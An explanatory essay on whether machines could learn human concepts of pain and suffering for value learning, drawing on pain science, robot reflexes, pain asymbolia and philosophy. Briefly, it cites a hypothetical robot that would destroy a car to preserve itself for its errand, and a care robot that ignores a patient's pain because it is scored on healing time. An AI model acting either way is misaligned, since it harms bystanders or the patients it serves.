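# Whether machines can acquire human concepts of pain and suffering for value learning

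## What do pain, suffering and value learning mean?

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence (AI) research on machines that infer from evidence what people value, or what is good for them, instead of following a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. Pain is one of the first things such a machine would have to get right. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, but people accept it from dentists and physiotherapists, and nobody can observe another person's pain directly.

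Suppose a care robot is looking after an 84-year-old man with a pressure sore on his heel. It can scrape away the dead tissue in ten minutes, or apply a dressing that softens the tissue over several weeks. The robot has to find out which treatment hurts, how badly, and whether faster healing is worth the pain. It has tried each once. During the scraping, the man jerked his foot back and said "I'm all right, carry on", and his heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute to 92. Under the dressing, he lay still and said nothing, and his heart rate stayed at 70. This suggests that the scraping hurt, but the jerk may have been a reflex, the words may have been politeness, and his heart may have sped up because a machine with a blade was holding his foot. Even if the scraping did hurt, the robot can't tell from its records how much that mattered to him.

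### Nociception and pain

A body reacts to injury whether or not the person feels anything. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. According to *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, thin nerve fibres respond to the stimulus and carry a signal to the spinal cord. Cells there pass it on to motor neurons, which pull the limb away, and to the nerves that raise heart rate and blood pressure. Because most of this circuit lies in the spinal cord, a patient under general anaesthesia can respond to the surgeon's knife with a faster heart rate and higher blood pressure while feeling no pain. The circuit can therefore produce two of the three things the care robot has to go on, the jerk of the foot and the rise in heart rate, without any experience.

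Pain is an experience, although people often talk as if it were a condition of a body part, as in "there is a pain in my thigh." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pain* gives the example of a man with an injured thigh who takes a completely effective painkiller. The damage is still there, but nobody would insist that he is still in pain. So a robot that carefully examined his thigh could learn about the damage without learning whether he was in pain.

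Most clinicians and researchers use the definition of pain from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which adopted its first version in 1979 and revised it in 2020. The current version defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". The word "resembling" allows for pain in people whose bodies show no damage. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* (Reneman, Selb and colleagues, 2022) reports that the World Health Organization has included the current wording in the latest revision of its International Classification of Diseases.

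*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the task force replaced "aversive" in an earlier draft with "unpleasant". When IASP put the draft out for comment, 808 people in 46 countries replied, of whom 41.7% were satisfied and 41.5% dissatisfied. Some complained that "aversive" is hard to understand and translate, and that people do not always avoid pain, with athletes as the usual example. "Aversive" implies an urge to get away, whereas "unpleasant" describes how pain feels. This difference matters for machines because engineers can easily build a robot that backs away from whatever damages it, but backing away would not satisfy the definition.

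The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) attached six notes to its definition of pain. Pain is always personal, and biological, psychological and social factors influence it to varying degrees. Pain and nociception are different phenomena, and nobody can infer pain from the activity of sensory neurons alone. People learn the concept of pain through life experience. People should respect a person's report of an experience as pain. Pain is usually adaptive, but it can also harm a person's functioning and well-being. Speech is only one of several ways to express pain, and a human or an animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain.

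The last of these has a grim history. *Don't tell me, show me* (Jordan, Martens and Birnie, 2021) recalls Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had heart surgery in the mid-1980s. Doctors gave him a paralysing drug but no anaesthetic. He was conscious throughout the operation and died five weeks later. A paralysed newborn can't move or speak, so anyone relying on movement and words would have recorded no sign of pain. The 1979 definition ended with the phrase "or described in terms of such damage", which critics took to exclude infants and everyone else who cannot describe anything. *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* (Aydede, 2019) replied that the critics had misread "or" as "and", since the first half of the definition already covered infants. That seems right as logic, but IASP changed the phrase anyway.

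The 2019 draft of the note on reports said that a report of pain "should be accepted as such and respected", but the final text weakens this to "respected". Some people who commented on the draft had raised the problem of patients who misrepresent their pain for gain. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner point out that a clinician can respect a report without believing it. They argue that pain should require nociception, understood more broadly than it is now, and that the clinician should judge whether it is present. In their view, a patient who doesn't meet this requirement has real distress that needs another explanation. Isabel Jordan, who had years of undiagnosed pain from her teens, describes being subject to this kind of judgement. She met more stigma and got less help the longer she went without a diagnosis.

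The dispute over the word "pain" matters less for a machine meant to act for people's good than it does for a clinic. If the man's heel feels dreadful and no test can find the cause, the experience is just as bad for him whether or not it qualifies as pain.

### How it feels, how much it bothers, and suffering

Researchers divide pain into a sensory component, which is what the pain feels like and where it is, and an affective component, which is how unpleasant it is. The standard instructions for volunteers, reproduced in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, compare the intensity of pain to the loudness of a radio and its unpleasantness to how much the sound bothers the listener. The two usually rise and fall together. In *Pain and the emotional brain*, Stankewitz, Mayr and colleagues (2023) applied painful cold to the hands of 20 healthy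 people, 48 times each, and had them rate every trial on both scales. The ratings correlated strongly (0.86), though they differed in 75% of trials, mostly by small amounts. It is less clear whether one component can be changed without changing the other. *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997) reported that hypnotic suggestion changed unpleasantness but not intensity, but, as Stankewitz and colleagues note, a later hypnosis study failed to separate them. *Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional‐Motivational and Sensory‐Discriminative Pain Responses* gives everyday examples of the two separating, such as painful massages and hot chilli that people enjoy. People in pain do not generally distinguish between the two, so a patient who answers "seven out of ten" may be rating intensity, unpleasantness or some mixture.

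Suffering is a broader state of distress. Pain can cause it, but so can grief or dread, and a stubbed toe hurts without causing much of it. Researchers disagree on a more precise definition. Bueno-Gómez (2017), in *Conceptualizing suffering and pain*, requires that the experience affect a person severely, in body and mind and in their existence as a whole. Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues, in *Defining suffering in pain*, reviewed the literature on suffering that comes with pain and found no consensus on what it includes. Some experimenters now have volunteers rate this suffering on a third scale, beside intensity and unpleasantness. One practical reason, given in *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering*, is that the extremely high pain scores clinicians often see may contain suffering that patients had nowhere else to record.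 The man with the sore heel might have a mild ache but take it as a sign that he will never walk again, in which case measuring only the ache would miss most of his distress.

### Value learning

Programmers have traditionally told machines what to aim for. A care robot with the goal "heal the sore as fast as possible" would scrape the sore every time. If its makers add the rule "never cause pain", it will never scrape, even for a patient who would gladly accept ten minutes of pain to be walking again by the weekend. Programmers could keep adding rules, but the right answer depends on the patient, whom they have not met.

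Alternatively, the machine can infer what matters to people. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the value learning problem as building AI systems that learn human values and then act on them. One early proposal was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what someone does and infers the goals that would explain it. Companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which is a limited form of value learning.

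Most such methods treat a person's values as preferences in the economist's sense, meaning whatever determines a choice between options. Sotala objects that this leaves out what happens inside the person. In one of his examples, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A machine that learned only from the pointing would infer that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala also draws on research showing that wanting and liking are distinct processes in the brain, and that an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other.

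The gap is easy to see with pain. Suppose the man lets the robot scrape his heel every Tuesday. The robot can infer from his choices that he prefers scraping to the dressing, but not whether he barely notices the scraping or dreads it every Monday night. A robot that cared for him would need this information, if only to decide whether to offer an anaesthetic.

Let W be how bad an experience is for the person having it. The machine never observes W, so it estimates W from behaviour, B (the jerk of the foot), reports, R ("I'm all right"), and physiological signals, P (the heart rate, or in other settings a brain scan). In a 2019 letter, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues urged IASP's task force to make much the same separation between an experience and the evidence for it. According to Raja and colleagues, Singer's group argued that the old definition conflated what it is to be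 in pain with how to tell that someone is, and suggested a separate list of verbal, physiological, behavioural and neural signs.

Writing Pr for probability, so as not to confuse it with the signals P, the robot needs Pr(W | B, R, P): how probable each level of W is, given what it has observed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives

Pr(W | B, R, P) ∝ Pr(B, R, P | W) × Pr(W).

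The last factor is what the robot expected before the treatment began. The problem lies in the factor before it, which is a theory of how experiences produce signs. A man for whom the scraping was terrible might jerk his foot, say he was all right, and show a heart rate rise of 22 beats a minute one time in ten, if he is stoical. A man who hardly minded it might also do so one time in ten, if robots make him nervous. With those figures, the signs don't change the robot's estimate. Repeating the treatment would not help as long as the robot's theory gives both men the same odds. Its makers can't correct the theory by looking up the true values of W, because nobody has them.

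### Having the concept, having the pain, and minding

Estimating W for one man and one heel takes less than knowing what pain is. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views, on which concepts are representations in the mind (the default view in cognitive science), abstract objects such as the meanings of words, or abilities. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. This view is the most convenient for asking about machines, because an examiner can test an ability without first settling what goes on inside. Its critics reply that abilities need explaining and that inner representations explain them, which is a fair reason to look inside the machine as well.

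Someone with the concept of pain can classify sunburn and labour as painful, and itching and nausea as something else. They can infer that a man with a sore heel will sleep badly, that a local anaesthetic would help, and that he would give something up to make the pain stop. They can also do this for cases they have never met. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* describes a similar standard in animal research, where researchers often judge whether an animal has a concept by checking whether its responses generalise across a whole category. A robot that had only stored the rule "jerk plus fast pulse means pain" would wrongly attribute pain to the anaesthetised patient and would miss Jeffrey Lawson's pain.

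IASP notes that individuals learn the concept of pain through life experience. This describes how people acquire the concept, but leaves open whether a robot, which has never been hurt, could acquire it another way.

It also implies that pain and the concept of pain are different things. A newborn feels pain before it has learned any concept. Aydede illustrates the general point with taste, since a person can taste something without being able to recognise or categorise it. So feeling pain does not require understanding it. Understanding pain does not guarantee caring about it either, because a torturer can understand pain well and still inflict it. A toddler can also care without understanding, as when she pats her brother's burned arm to comfort him.

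These are separate questions for the robot. Whether it feels pain depends on whether anything is ever unpleasant for it. Its understanding of pain depends on how well it classifies cases of pain, draws inferences about them and handles new ones. Whether it cares, in the sense that matters to the man with the sore heel, depends on whether its estimate of W changes which treatment he gets. A robot could estimate W almost perfectly but give the estimate no weight, and keep scraping because its makers score it on healing time.

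## What does a concept of pain need beyond self-preservation?

Nothing is at stake for the care robot when it scrapes the man's heel. Its makers could change that by giving it a body that detects damage and protects itself. The robot would then have a state that works somewhat like pain and could understand the man's pain by analogy with that state. Richardson, Sur and Ben Amor suggest in *Should Robots Feel Pain?* that a robot that learns to connect certain scenes with its own bad internal states could come to understand why other robots and living things behave as they do in such scenes.

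The analogy would probably work for simple cases. If the robot's arm pulls back when something hard presses into it, the robot has a model for why the man's foot jerked. How much further the analogy extends depends on what the robot's own state consists of, which is easy to check because engineers have already built such robots.

### Robots with pain reflexes

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, gave a robot arm a simulated skin. It is two centimetres thick, with three layers in roughly the proportions of human skin, and artificial neurons fill each layer. When an object presses into the skin, the software works out how many neurons it reaches. In the top layer the number is

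r = ρ × πδ(2Rδ − δ²),

where δ is the depth of the dent, R is the radius of the object, and ρ is the density of the neurons, ten million per cubic metre. An object with a radius of ten centimetres sets off about six neurons if it presses in by one millimetre, and about 25 if it presses in by two. Three further signals rise with the speed of the contact, the stress on the skin and the number of repeated knocks.

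The software compares these signals with three thresholds and sorts the contact into one of four classes. In the "no pain" class, the arm continues its task and corrects for the nudge. "Light pain" makes it retract smoothly and return, and "moderate pain" makes it retract faster and further. In "severe pain", the arm abandons the task and goes passive, and its motors only cancel its weight and damp its movement until a person helps. For the physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin replaced the simulated skin with a fingertip sensor. Someone pressed it with a finger or lightly touched it with a plastic cup of freshly boiled water. In response, every joint moved by five degrees and the arm waited four seconds.

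Despite their paper's title, Kuehn and Haddadin write that they model nociceptive signals, not the emotional experience of pain. Kuehn also says in *Worlds of Pain*, an essay in the magazine Real Life, that robot pain differs from human pain.

Later designs are faster or cover more of the body, but they use the same kind of calculation. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered a robot arm with ten pressure pads and converted the change in pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain is 0 below 6 hectopascals and rises smoothly to 0.35 at 12 and 1 at 20. The 0.35 comes from how far human joints move in mild and strong withdrawal reflexes, and the pressure thresholds come from trial and error on this robot. *ReflexArc* (2026) describes a humanoid in a touch-sensitive suit that pulls away within ten milliseconds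 of a hazardous collision.

The electronic skin in City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) also detects injury to itself. According to TechSpot, each sensor sends out regular pulses to show it is working, and when the pulses stop, the system marks that patch as damaged. In one test, the skin drove a robotic face whose expression changed with the force on the skin. The university calls this a new standard for "empathetic" robotics. A grimace might well help a person notice they are leaning on the robot too hard, but it depends only on the robot's own skin, and nothing in the design detects how anyone else feels.

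People also readily judge simple reactions to be human-like. Fifteen volunteers compared three reflexes in Babayeva and colleagues' robot arm, one of which the team had modelled on human withdrawal movements. The volunteers rated a different reflex the most human-like, although it was a preset movement of the same four joints wherever they touched the arm.

All these machines estimate how dangerous a contact is and then move. This is artificial nociception, as Babayeva and colleagues themselves say, and it corresponds to the part of the human pain system that still works under general anaesthesia. Richardson and colleagues similarly criticise Kuehn and Haddadin's system as "Cartesian", after Descartes's picture of pain as a disturbance that nerve fibres carry to the brain. They want robots in which pain also shapes learning, memory and anticipation. In one of their proposed tests, a robot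 must reach for things while a rotating bar sweeps past its arms. They rule out any solution in which a programmer has simply set pain to 1 whenever the torque on the arm passes a threshold. The robot must learn what is about to harm it and weigh that harm against its task. A robot that passed would capture much more of what pain is used for than a reflex arm does, but it would still treat pain only as a warning of damage.

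### Machines with something to lose

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes machines with more reason to protect themselves than a steel arm that someone else repairs. The proposal is modeled on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, chemistry and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. A machine made of soft material could tear, and sensors throughout its body could let it monitor its own condition and act to preserve it. Man and Damasio think such machines would have something equivalent to feelings. They accept that current robots have none, as Science News reported in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, and they would add empathy to keep a self-protecting machine from becoming dangerous.

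Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small version in software. It is a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, and its vulnerable part is its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can adjust the rate. The proposed change is a fixed step up if the network classifies the current digit as 5 or more, and a fixed step down if it classifies it as 4 or less. The network trains one simulated copy of itself on recent images at the new rate and another at the old rate, and accepts the change if the first copy is more accurate. Man and colleagues compare the network to an agent that must tell coffee from beer while also needing a drink now and then to regulate its alertness.

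They then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that pictures of a zero might suddenly count as nines. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to chance while the self-regulating one kept learning. So a network can benefit when its own working condition depends on what it recognises, at least on the two simple image collections they tried.

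The network has less at stake than the coffee and beer example suggests. In the published pseudocode, it always receives the change it predicted, even when it misreads the digit, so it never undergoes the effect of the digit it was actually shown. Its "homeostatic well-being", as Man and colleagues call it, is a single number. A better machine could have a body that wears out and many numbers to keep in range. It could learn from this that some events leave a creature less able to function, which is certainly part of what people know about pain.

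Self-preservation doesn't need anything like pain. In *Suffering due to self-needs*, Hyvärinen describes a very intelligent robot sent to fetch a bottle of milk. If a car is about to run it over, the robot might decide to destroy the car, because a wrecked robot can't deliver milk. It would have this reason to protect itself whether or not damage felt like anything. If a machine can have full self-preservation without pain, studying its own self-preservation may teach it very little about pain.

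### When relief and survival conflict

Painkillers are a problem for the analogy between pain and a machine's warning states. If a machine's bad states matter only as warnings, a painkiller would be harmful, because it removes the warning and leaves the damage. But a woman whose broken wrist is already set and in plaster has acted on the warning, and she still wants the ache to stop. Most people would think a doctor who refused her a painkiller on the grounds that the ache was informative had misunderstood what is bad about pain.

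The conflict is sharper near the end of life. Suppose a patient with terminal cancer can choose between a treatment that gives her six months in severe pain and comfort care that gives her three months with almost none. Let v be what a month without pain is worth to her, and w how bad a month of the severe pain is. If the months simply add up, comfort care is worth 3v and the treatment 6(v − w), so comfort care is better for her whenever w is more than half of v. If w is greater than v, each extra month of the treatment makes things worse, and she may want to die. A machine that ranks options by survival doesn't take w into account, so it would always choose the treatment and would have to regard her wish to die as a malfunction.

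People sometimes want to die because of pain. That makes sense if pain is bad in itself, but not if it is only an alarm for threats to life. People don't always put relief first, however. A patient might accept six more months of painful life because her daughter is getting married in the fifth, and a machine that minimised pain would fail her as badly as one that only prolonged life would fail a patient who wants to die.

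Programmers can write software that ends itself, but this does not supply what a concept of pain needs beyond self-preservation. Hyvärinen describes an agent that concludes it can't do its task and shuts down, which frees processors for other agents. He also mentions a speculative suggestion that a gravely ill person's suicide might spread that person's genes by helping their relatives. The software stops to save resources, and the evolutionary story, if true, concerns how a tendency arose. Neither account includes the patient's wish for an experience to end.

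Pain is also a poor measure of danger. Carbon monoxide can kill people in their sleep without hurting them, while cluster headaches are agonising and do the body little harm. A defender of the self-preservation proposal could answer that pain depends on threat as the person experiences it. *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* (Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk, 2018) proposes defining pain as a bodily experience that reflects the person's "apprehension of threat to their bodily or existential integrity". This covers pain without visible damage. But somebody having their fiftieth cluster headache may know that it will pass and leave them unharmed, and it still hurts just as much. The apprehension would therefore have to be something other than a belief that one is in danger, and a machine that only predicts danger would not have learned what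 it is.

### Pain asymbolia

The argument so far has assumed that people mind pain. A pain that isn't unpleasant sounds like a contradiction to most people, but *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recounts how clinical cases have made philosophers less confident that it is one. The most discussed is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage, in which patients say they feel pain but are not bothered by it.

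Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described pain asymbolia in 1928. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes their account of a patient who laughed contentedly when they pricked her palm, said that it hurt, and held the hand out for more. A patient in a later report said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues tested six patients with pinpricks, pinching, heat and heavy pressure, and threatened them with slaps and with needles near the eyes. The patients flinched little or not at all. None became angry, and some laughed. The researchers also gave three of the six electric shocks, and measured the current at which the shocks became painful and the current at which they became intolerable. Pain began at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The difference between the two currents, a measure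 of endurance, was more than 600% greater in the patients.

In his 2007 book, the philosopher Nikola Grahek argued that these patients have the sensation of pain without its painfulness. If he is right, the sensory component of pain can occur without the affective one. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, thinks the pain is unchanged and the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. According to Griffith and Kind, David Bain combines the two views, holding that the patients don't care about their bodies and that the painfulness is also missing.

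The patients' failure to react to threats is the best evidence for Klein. A raised hand causes no pain, so a missing component of pain can't by itself explain why they didn't flinch from it. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes Berthier's team as finding that five of the six patients did not react to spoken threats either. Grahek could reply that the damaged areas also process visual threats. Even so, as the review of *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected, an inability to connect a needle with harm does not explain why the pain it causes isn't unpleasant.

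Gerrans argues that the anatomy is a problem for Grahek's side. Research links distress to the front of the insula, a fold of the brain's surface that handles signals from the body, but the damage in asymbolia is towards the back. He proposes instead that the back of the insula helps build the brain's model of a bodily self, and that when this model fails, the patient registers the pain but not as something happening to anyone who matters.

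Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain at all. The best-known quotations are weaker evidence when read in full. When one of Schilder and Stengel's patients was asked whether a prick to her left hand had hurt, she said that it hurt but she didn't know what it was, and that maybe it was her heart. The question was also leading. In a second study, of ten patients, five lost their asymbolia as they recovered from aphasia, a disorder of language, and two said afterwards that they remembered the researchers hurting them but had not felt it. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is a symptom of several different conditions, and that philosophers should stop using it as evidence about pain, at least for now. The disagreement is partly about classification, and *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) traces its history.

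The language problem does not defeat Grahek's case, since a brain injury that affects pain will often affect neighbouring functions too. His case would be stronger if the patients who could speak normally gave the clearest reports of pain. But in the 1948 study that Griffith and Kind use as an example of asymbolia with little or no aphasia, two patients repeatedly said that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Patients like these may not have asymbolia. That leaves a handful of people with brain damage, too few to establish that pain can lack all unpleasantness.

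There is better support for a weaker claim, that people can react protectively to a painful stimulus without being much distressed by it. Surgeons once treated some chronic pain with lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain. Gerrans reports that these patients described their pain as having the same intensity and character as before, but it no longer troubled them. Their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were intact and often exaggerated. Lobotomy blunted people's emotions in general, so their calm may not have been specific to pain. Still, they jerked away vigorously from stimuli that hardly distressed them, and jerking away is the only part of pain that the robot arms copy.

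### What would a machine have to represent?

Philosophers have several theories of what pain is, and a machine would have to learn something different under each to acquire the concept. The oldest and simplest theory treats pain as a kind of perception. Pain represents damage or disturbance in the body, as sight represents things in a room. On this view, a machine would have to represent where the disturbance is, what kind it is and how far it extends, and the electronic skins already do some of this. But a woman can learn all of that about her wrist from an X-ray, and learning it that way doesn't hurt. *Towards Affective-Evaluativism* describes how philosophers added to the perceptual view because a description of tissue doesn't capture what is unpleasant about pain.

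Evaluativism adds that an unpleasant pain in the heel represents the state of the heel as bad for the person. A machine with this concept needs to represent a person as well as a body part, along with a degree of badness, since one pain can be worse than another. This is an advance on a damage detector, because a surgeon's cut in a numbed hand and a cut from a kitchen knife may do the same damage, but the person experiences only the second as bad.

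Painkillers again raise a problem for evaluativism. If the pain is a message that the heel is in a bad state, a painkiller removes the message and leaves the heel as it was, and it is hard to see why anyone should want that. Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, accepts that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself, and not only for what it leads to, but argues that evaluativism can account for this. *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* presses the objection against him. Whoever is right, a machine that acts for the man's good has to count both the sore and his experience of it as bad. Even if the sore explains why the experience is bad, as evaluativism holds, the machine must still count the experience separately.

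Klein defends imperativism, the theory that pain is a command to protect part of the body. A command such as "Guard that foot" is neither true nor false, and a person can only obey it or not. To model pain this way, a machine would represent a body part, what to do about it, and how urgent the command is. Kuehn and Haddadin's controller comes close to issuing such commands, with retraction as the action and the four classes as the levels of urgency. A satellite navigation system also comes close when it gives drivers directions, but those directions don't hurt. A command is not unpleasant merely because it is a command, and it gives the listener no reason to obey unless they already accept the authority behind it or care about what it protects.

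Klein reads asymbolia as a case in which the patient still receives the command but has stopped caring about the body it concerns, much as a soldier who has given up on the war might hear a command and stay where he is. Martinez, in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, instead sketches a command theory that keeps to Grahek's main insights. On Klein's account, a machine would have to learn more than the command, because whether the command matters depends on the person's attitude towards their own body.

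Functionalists define pain as whatever state injury usually causes and which in turn causes wincing, worry, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. On this view, a machine would have to represent all these causes and effects, including how the state interacts with what the person believes and wants. That is much more than any reflex arm computes, but functionalism is the most encouraging theory for machine learning, since a machine could in principle learn a pattern of causes and effects by observation.

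One objection to functionalism is that something could seemingly play the whole functional role of pain and feel nothing. Engineers could give Kuehn and Haddadin's robot arm memory, then anticipation, then complaints, then requests for an anaesthetic, and there is no obvious step at which the arm would begin to feel pain. A functionalist will answer that people who say this are still picturing a simple machine, and that by the end nothing would be missing. Neither side has a test that would persuade the other. Real Life quotes a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 essay on why nobody can make a computer that feels pain. If pain is essentially biological, bound up with birth, death and reproduction, then a roboticist can no more produce real pain than a master cabinetmaker today can produce a genuine Hepplewhite chair. But that cabinetmaker may still know everything about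 Hepplewhite chairs. Similarly, even if functionalism is wrong about what pain is, pain's causes and effects may be most of what a machine needs to know to recognise pain and predict how it will affect someone.

### Suffering

A machine that had all this right about the man's heel could still miss most of what he is going through. The physician Eric Cassell held that people suffer when something destroys or threatens their intactness as persons, which Hyvärinen explains includes their self-image as well as their body. To apply Cassell's account, the machine would have to represent what this man's life consists of. If he has walked to the same allotment every morning for forty years, the sore threatens that part of his life as well as his heel, and a robot could not learn this by mapping the nerves in his foot.

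Cassell's account has trouble with infants. Jeffrey Lawson, a baby who had surgery without anaesthetic, clearly suffered, yet he had no plans and presumably no self-image that the surgery could threaten. If a threat to the body is enough for suffering, then a broken toe also counts as suffering, and so does a pinprick that a patient with pain asymbolia laughs at.

The philosopher Michael Brady defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that the person wants to be rid of. This explains why the laughing patient isn't suffering, and it can include a baby if babies can have such a simple desire. To have this concept, a machine must represent a desire about an experience rather than about a body part such as a foot, which no damage detector does.

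Grief is the difficult case for Brady's account. A widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief overnight because she thinks her husband's death ought to hurt, yet she is still suffering. Brady could say that part of her wants the grief to stop while another part won't allow it. If that is true, the machine has to represent her as divided about her own suffering, and it can't infer from her refusal that she is content. The account also counts even a mild itch as suffering, since people want to be rid of it, so it needs a further condition about severity.

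Hyvärinen's own theory comes from computer science. A program that learns from rewards keeps a prediction of how much reward it will get, and after each step it computes an error:

error = reward received − reward predicted.

A negative error means that things went worse than expected, and Hyvärinen treats such frustration as a basic cause of suffering. He also explains threats to the self as frustration. People want to survive in the long term, and they judge themselves against a standard of how well they should be doing, which they set partly by comparing themselves with others. Falling short of that standard is frustration on a longer timescale, and Hyvärinen links it to low self-esteem and depression. To use this theory, a machine would need to know the man's goals, what he expected and whom he compares himself with. For example, the same ache on Monday would be worse if the nurse had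 promised he would be walking by the weekend.

A man whose back has hurt every day for ten years predicts the pain accurately, so his prediction errors may have shrunk to nothing, yet he still suffers. Hyvärinen, who explains suffering as frustration, can answer that the standard by which people judge their lives need not fall as fast as their expectations, and that biology may fix part of that standard. Simple programs are harder for him to account for. A few lines of code can compute a prediction error thousands of times a second, so either very simple programs suffer or frustration needs some further ingredient before it amounts to suffering. Frustration also seems the wrong explanation for plain agony, such as the pain of kidney stones, which would be dreadful even if the patient fully expected it.

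### What a damage detector leaves out

None of these theories is secure, and a machine's makers would be unwise to build in only one. But the cases that cause trouble for the theories are cases a care robot would actually meet, and to handle them it would have to represent several things that the reflex arms and the self-regulating network do not:

- The experience as distinct from the injury. Otherwise a painkiller that leaves the sore unchanged will look useless, or harmful.
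- How unpleasant the pain is, separately from how strong it is and where. The pressure on a sensor corresponds at best to the second and third.
- The person for whom it is bad. A detector registers harm to its own body, and a steel arm's thresholds are no guide to the heel of an 84-year-old.
- What the person takes the pain to mean, such as the end of his walks to the allotment.
- How the experience extends over time, including dread beforehand and the prospect that it will never stop.
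- What the person wants done about the experience. The answer can be "nothing", as with the widow, and she may still be suffering.
- How relief compares with everything else the person cares about. One cancer patient gives up three months of life to be free of pain, and another bears the pain for the sake of a wedding.

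## How far does human pain diverge from bodily damage?

Military surgeons have long had reason to doubt that pain closely matches bodily damage. According to The Conversation's *Emotions affect how pain feels, as soldiers know only too well*, the surgeon A. Copland Hutchinson wrote in 1816 that the soldiers and sailors whose limbs he amputated all gave him much the same account, that they had hardly noticed the wound until they found they couldn't move the limb. If pain nearly always matched damage, a care robot could manage with a damage detector. It would miss what the sore means to the man, but it would detect when he was hurting and roughly how much.

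### Injuries that don't hurt at first

*Pain in men wounded in battle* (Beecher, 1946) describes 215 seriously wounded soldiers whom the American physician Henry Beecher and his team questioned on the Italian front in 1943 and 1944. Each man had an extensive soft-tissue injury, a compound fracture of a long bone, or a penetrating wound of the head, chest or abdomen. Beecher left out anyone who was confused or in shock. About a third of the men said they felt no pain, and another quarter said they felt only slight pain. Three-quarters did not ask for pain relief even when the team offered it.

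The Conversation recounts that badly wounded soldiers who reported no pain would still curse a medic who was rough with a needle, so they could still feel pain. A machine that ranked injuries by tissue damage would put the needle far below a shattered leg, but some of these men evidently minded the needle more.

Beecher thought the explanation was what the wound meant to the patient. For a soldier near Cassino, it meant leaving the fighting for the safety of a hospital, while for a civilian in a car crash, a similar injury was the start of a disaster. *Beecher as Clinical Investigator* (Benedetti, 2016) describes Beecher's view that emotion can alter the nociceptive signal itself.

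Relief at escaping danger can't be the whole explanation, because civilians also have painless injuries. In a 1982 study, Melzack, Wall and Ty questioned 138 alert and coherent patients at an emergency clinic. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005), 51 (37%) said they had felt no pain at the time of injury. For most of the 51, pain began within an hour, but for a few it took nine hours or more. None of the patients expected to gain from being hurt. Mostly they were embarrassed at looking careless or worried about losing wages.

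Of the 46 patients with only skin injuries, such as cuts and burns, 53% had a pain-free period, compared with 28% of the 86 with deeper injuries, such as fractures and sprains. A damage detector would therefore have had some success at predicting pain in this clinic, but less at predicting its emotional component. On a standard questionnaire, patients in pain had ordinary scores for how the pain felt but very low scores for its emotional component, compared with chronic pain patients.

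Beecher asked the soldiers about their current pain, but the clinic patients had to remember how they had felt when they were hurt. Both studies excluded patients in shock, and the clinic study also excluded life-threatening injuries. The exact percentages may not apply to injured people in general, but the studies leave little doubt that a serious injury can be painless for a while.

### Worn spines and torn shoulders

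Damage can also build up over decades without hurting. The discs between the bones of the spine dry out, flatten and bulge as people age, and these changes show clearly on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A systematic review of 33 studies, covering 3,110 people with no back pain, estimated that disc degeneration is present in about 37% of pain-free people at age 20 and 96% at age 80, as cited in *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The share with wear in the small joints at the back of the spine rises from 4% to 83% over the same ages, according to a chart of the review's figures from ReturnToWorkSA, South Australia's work-injury insurer.

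Shoulders are similar. In *Incidental Rotator Cuff Abnormalities on Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Ibounig, Järvinen and colleagues (2026) scanned both shoulders of 602 Finns aged 41 to 76, recruited from a national health survey regardless of whether their shoulders hurt. Radiologists who did not know which participants had symptoms found an abnormal tendon in 96% of the shoulders without symptoms and 98% of those with them.

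Only tears through the full thickness of a tendon were clearly more common in the shoulders with symptoms, at 14.6% against 6.5%. Adjusting for the results of a physical examination nearly eliminated even this difference, though that may be an overcorrection, since some of the examination works by provoking pain. But 17 of the 26 people with full tears on both sides had no symptoms in either shoulder.

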